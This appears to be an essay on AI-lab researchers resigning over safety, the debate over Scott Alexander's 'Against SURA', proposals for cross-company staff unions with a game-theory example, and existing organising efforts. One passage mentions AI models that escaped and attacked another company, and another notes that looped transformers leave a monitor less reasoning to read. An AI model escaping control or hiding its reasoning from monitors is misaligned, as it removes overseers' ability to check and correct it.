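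Four days after the post, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to let in embedded evaluators. If Coxon changed any company decision, it was probably this one. But executives already had other reasons to act, so he may only have brought the promise forward. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. It set out five things he wanted from AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken alone.

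Coxon's effect on politics is easier to see. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduces the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's importance to American voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came with questions. Robert O'Callahan, who was helping to design faster and cheaper AI chips at Google DeepMind, also resigned, saying that AI was already progressing too fast.

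### Earlier resignations

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because he thought it put new products ahead of safety. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) connects this complaint with the open letter from former staff a few weeks later. OpenAI broke up his team, the opposite of what he wanted, but within two weeks it had set up a board committee on safety and security. The departures may not have been the reason, since Altman was one of the committee's first members and the company was starting to train a new model. But the committee has lasted, and it can now halt a release. Leike went to Anthropic, so his departure also helped a competitor.

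Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026), he did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Outsiders cannot tell whether Sharma had that change in mind, and he made no demand that colleagues who wanted to support him could repeat.

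Zoë Hitzig was much more specific when she left OpenAI the same week. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT in an essay for The New York Times. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that an advertising business built on this information would come to influence them in ways nobody understood. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, and there is no sign that her essay made the company give up advertising.

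Hitzig made the clearest demand but seems to have changed the least. She asked a company that needed money to give up a large source of revenue, and losing one researcher could not cost it nearly as much. Coxon asked for something vaguer, but he spoke seven weeks after the public learned that AI models had escaped and attacked another company. Colleagues, reporters and politicians were already worried, and his resignation gave them a reason to say so.

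Staff who are thinking of resigning could also threaten to leave unless the company meets a particular demand, an option they may have overlooked and would lose by resigning. Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice, helps people who are thinking of leaving.

### The argument over SURA

As more researchers spoke of quitting, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA* on the discussion site LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to his full definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supporters believe that an AI company which takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals continue, and that a country should restrict AI even if others don't. They also believe that employees who take the danger seriously should quit, including those who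 work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors.

Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he favours Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead, use their lead to make advanced AI safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Plan C requires worried people to work at the leading companies, so he thinks a campaign for them to leave would damage Plan C in order to help Plan A, which is less likely to happen.

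A simple calculation shows where he and his critics differ. Let a be the chance of a worldwide pause, and c the chance that Plan C works if there is no pause. If a pause always leads to a good outcome,

chance of a good outcome = a + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose a is 10% and c is 70%. If a wave of resignations lowers c by one percentage point, it has to raise a by about three points to be worthwhile. If c is 20%, it has to raise a by just over one point. People who expect Plan C to fail therefore have much better reason to quit. Alexander is more optimistic. He puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

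Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA, but he thinks a few more public resignations might even help it. He also objects to the excuse that if one person doesn't build a dangerous thing, another will. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that Plan C amounts in practice to an open race, because under both, the good side is supposed to build powerful AI as fast as possible before the bad side does. This seems right about the early stage of Plan C. The two differ later, when the leading company in Plan C is supposed to use its lead to work on safety, but employees have trouble guaranteeing that it would.

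*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests a pause that Alexander's argument doesn't rule out. A company could stop training more capable models, move its researchers to safety and product work, and resume training if no rival paused too. It would keep its worried staff and lose only some of its lead. For staff who stay, this would also be a better demand than a permanent halt, since management could agree to it for three months and see what happened.

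### Who would take the job?

A researcher thinking of leaving has to consider who would replace her, as well as how her departure would affect the whole field. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so someone just as able would replace her without caring whether AI might kill everyone. He recommends that worried people take these jobs, announce beforehand which company actions would make them leave, and resign together with colleagues if the company takes any of them.

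Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers fear a catastrophe and all of them resign. The company soon fills 90 of the posts with people who don't share this fear, which leaves it with 1% fewer researchers and no internal critics.

Staff who stay can sometimes use their position to influence decisions. Lovely reported that Greg Brockman retreated over political donations after complaints from current OpenAI employees. Staff can have reason to object even at a company with a good reputation. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if it persuaded a particular federal court, and the order would expire after 45 days. He wants employees to complain loudly about this kind of thing and sometimes to quit over it.

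The main argument against staying is that worried researchers make their employer look responsible. A company can tell recruits and legislators that some of the experts most worried about AI are checking its models. Their work may also speed the company up, because customers won't buy a model that misbehaves. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says that people who leave the industry have often concluded they were "useful idiots" rather than the good guys.

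The resignation of concerned staff might not hurt the company's image much. Much of the work that makes a chatbot obey instructions also counts as alignment, the field that tries to make AI do what people intend. Most of the people who do this work for commercial reasons would stay, so the company could still point to a large alignment team.

Supporters of staying and supporters of organising also make assumptions that don't fit together well. If the company can easily replace a researcher, her resignation won't slow it down, but her threat to resign won't put pressure on it either. If she is nearly irreplaceable, both threatening to resign and actually resigning would have a powerful effect.

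Whether concerned staff should resign or stay depends on their job. A junior safety researcher whom many qualified people could replace would achieve little by leaving and might do useful work by staying. A leading pre-training researcher contributes directly to the models she fears and is hard to replace, so she has the weakest justification for carrying on as before and the most bargaining power before she leaves.

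### A union across companies

The dispute over SURA put Alexander in touch with people who were organising staff, and in November he published a proposal for employees to start a group at one company, perhaps with only two members. The group would not have to win a formal election or call itself a union, because US labour law protects some joint action by employees who have no union.

The group would begin with demands that affect both safety and working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or more staff for safety teams. Alexander thinks the automation of AI research would be an especially good first issue, because it threatens researchers' jobs and could attract colleagues who don't fear a catastrophe. The group might also demand a deadline for embedded evaluators, or figures on how the company divides its computing power. If management refused, members could threaten to strike.

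Groups at different companies would then make agreements with each other. Alexander's example is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes each piece of text through its layers of calculation once, while a looped one does so repeatedly. The looped one could therefore do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, and a monitor would have less to read.

In his story, OpenAI's leaders order researchers to switch to such a model. The staff refuse, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The organisers call their counterparts at Anthropic, who promise to strike if their own company builds it. Neither company then has to fear that the other will race ahead.

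Invented numbers make it easier to see why this could work. In each pair below, OpenAI's gain comes first.

| | Anthropic keeps its model readable | Anthropic builds a looped model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps its model readable | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| OpenAI builds a looped model | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If staff don't intervene, OpenAI does better by building the looped model whatever Anthropic does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Anthropic refuses to build, and 1 instead of 0 if Anthropic builds. Anthropic faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 1 each. Now suppose staff at either company would strike if it built the model, reducing its payoff by 3. Building would then bring 2 if the rival refused and -2 if the rival built, compared with 3 and 0 for refusing. Both companies now do better by refusing, and each gets 3. Executives who privately disliked the race might welcome the threat of a strike.

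Staff are also well placed to know whether their own company is cheating, since they would have to build the model. But to reassure the other group, they might have to discuss unreleased designs with a competitor's employees, which few people at OpenAI would do lightly after the October dismissals.

### Where the plan could fail

Alexander accepts that companies outside the agreement, such as Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could still build the looped model. He hopes that a deal between two leading companies would give the rest of the industry a standard and governments a starting point. If the two companies were a year ahead, their staff could delay the model by up to a year by refusing to build it. They might make the refusal temporary, as in Irving's version of a pause, so that their employers didn't fall behind without any benefit.

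Competition law is a more immediate problem. In the United States, rival companies that agree not to build a product may be breaking antitrust law. Workers who act together in their own interests are exempt, which is why Alexander thinks unions could negotiate where companies can't. But in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that a New York electricians' union had lost its exemption by joining with local employers to keep other manufacturers' equipment out of the city.

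If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make the deal, a court might therefore treat it as an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander says his example may be borderline legal, but he would welcome the attempt, partly because human-level AI could arrive before a lawsuit ended. That reason won't reassure an employee who expects human-level AI to take another twenty years.

A refusal to build a looped model also has little to do with pay or hours, so strikers might have no legal protection against dismissal. Alexander thinks they wouldn't need it, because a company would not fire dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each. He is probably right about a group that large, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October despite the bad publicity, so a new group of five would be in much more danger than an established one of 200.

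A group that starts with the issue of job losses also risks recruiting people who care mainly about their jobs. The company may be able to satisfy them with generous severance pay without changing its research plans. Something like this happened at one Lucas Aerospace plant, where 37 workers took redundancy payments while their stewards were still proposing new products.

Staff also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Fortune (2026) mentions a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Even colleagues who both put the risk at 5% might disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify it.

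Staff at rival companies can agree on something. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" included Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and senior people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reported in July. But signing required very little of them, whereas a strike over one model design would need people to agree about that design and give up their pay.

### The groups that exist

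| Effort | What staff want | Known support | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, announced in September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, and companies that keep their safety commitments | No public membership figure | No known negotiations with a company |
| Google DeepMind in Britain, union vote in May 2026 | An end to AI for military use | Staff voted in favour | Google kept its Pentagon contract |
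| Meta petition, May 2026 | No recording of employees' computer use to train AI | More than 1,600 signatures | Staff may pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time |
| Meta in Britain, union drive since spring 2026 | A say over monitoring and other changes at work | Hundreds of sign-ups by June, according to an organiser | No known recognition |

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is closest to what Alexander has in mind. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. The Irish Times reports that she encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". By November the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into ways to organise them. It has a general aim, but no public list of demands that a company could accept or refuse.

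The DeepMind staff wanted to influence their employer's choice of customers, but British law gives them little help with that. A union with enough support among workers can force an employer to recognise it, but the employer then has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military contracts as well, but it has shown no sign of wanting to, and its parent company gave Bansal no comment. In October, five months after the vote, DeepMind employees were still resigning over the Pentagon contract.

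The protest at Meta was about working conditions from the start. The company's Model Capability Initiative collects data such as employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. On 12 May staff in at least five American offices put up flyers for a petition against it. Roughly 2% of Meta's workforce signed the petition, and about a tenth of the company's staff lost their jobs the same month. In June Meta let staff pause the recording.

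This concession was real but small, because a single 30-minute pause leaves about 94% of an eight-hour day open to recording, and Meta can still use the data. In London, one employee changed their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began signing up colleagues with United Tech and Allied Workers, part of the Communication Workers Union. The organiser thought 500 members would be enough to win union recognition.

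None of these efforts is very large. According to Bansal, the biggest tech workers' unions in the United States are at the University of California, with about 2,100 members, and The New York Times, with more than 700. Neither employer is an AI company. A member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which formed in 2021, told her that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. He wants the union to establish job security before it makes more powerful demands, much as Alexander recommends.

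### Will AI replace the people who could strike?

Alexander urges staff to act soon because self-improving AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027. Some staff expect something similar. In an internal survey at Anthropic, one employee felt they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job", according to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*. The timing is uncertain, and Mowshowitz thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

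Leverage won't necessarily decline steadily until then. Suppose a project involves 100 equal pieces of work and 100 researchers each do one, so a single departure holds up 1% of it. If AI takes over 90 pieces and ten researchers do the rest, a departure still holds up 1%, but only nine colleagues can cover the work instead of 99. Those ten could probably bargain harder than before, but management would have chosen which ten to keep, and the other 90 could hardly bargain at all. Once AI can do the last ten pieces, a strike would barely disrupt the company's work.

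A company may concede little to people it no longer needs, as former Oracle employees found. In April, more than 600 of them signed a letter asking for better severance pay and longer healthcare. They say Oracle had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, but nothing happened. Meta's staff have more leverage because the company still wants the data they produce.

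Automation would also make agreements harder to enforce. Staff who win a promise in 2027 by threatening to strike can't enforce it the same way in 2029 if a strike would no longer hurt the company. They would do better to ask for something that other people can enforce, such as a law or a contract with an outside evaluator. Employees who are easy to replace can still tell the public what the company is doing, as long as people are still close enough to the work to know.

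### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's staff will find it easier to sell their shares after the company lists in November, although companies usually make employees wait several months. Someone who has sold can afford to leave, and loses less if a safety measure lowers the share price. The Free Press Journal notes that Google researchers who quit over safety had typically worked there for years and received their shares before leaving. Google has been listed since 2004, so they could sell those shares. Anthropic may therefore see more resignations on principle once its staff can sell, though people with unvested shares will still have a reason to stay.

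Staff who keep their shares will see every day how caution affects their wealth. If delaying a model cuts the share price by 10%, an employee with $5 million in stock loses $500,000 that day. Owning stock can also help them persuade colleagues, because arguing for a delay that would cost them that much shows they are serious. When they argue in public, it may be better to own none, as Coxon's case suggests.

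Shareholders of a listed company can also propose resolutions for a vote at its annual meeting. Federal rules have allowed this for small investors, such as those who have held $25,000 of voting stock for a year. But most resolutions are only advisory, and the company can often exclude a proposal about its ordinary business. That might include the release of a particular model.

Employees at Amazon organised over climate change. Some used their shares to propose that the company publish a plan for reducing its dependence on fossil fuels, and more than 8,000 colleagues signed a letter of support. The resolution failed in May 2019 with about 30% of the vote. That September, the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Investors and customers were also pressing the company, but the timing suggests that the staff campaign mattered. Amazon dismissed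 two of the campaign's leaders in 2020 and settled their complaint the following year.

Anthropic's staff could try something similar, perhaps with a resolution asking the company to report on what it would take to pause. The resolution could not pass without the founders, who control 50.1% of the vote on general business, but staff could still make them vote it down in public and learn how many other shareholders supported it.
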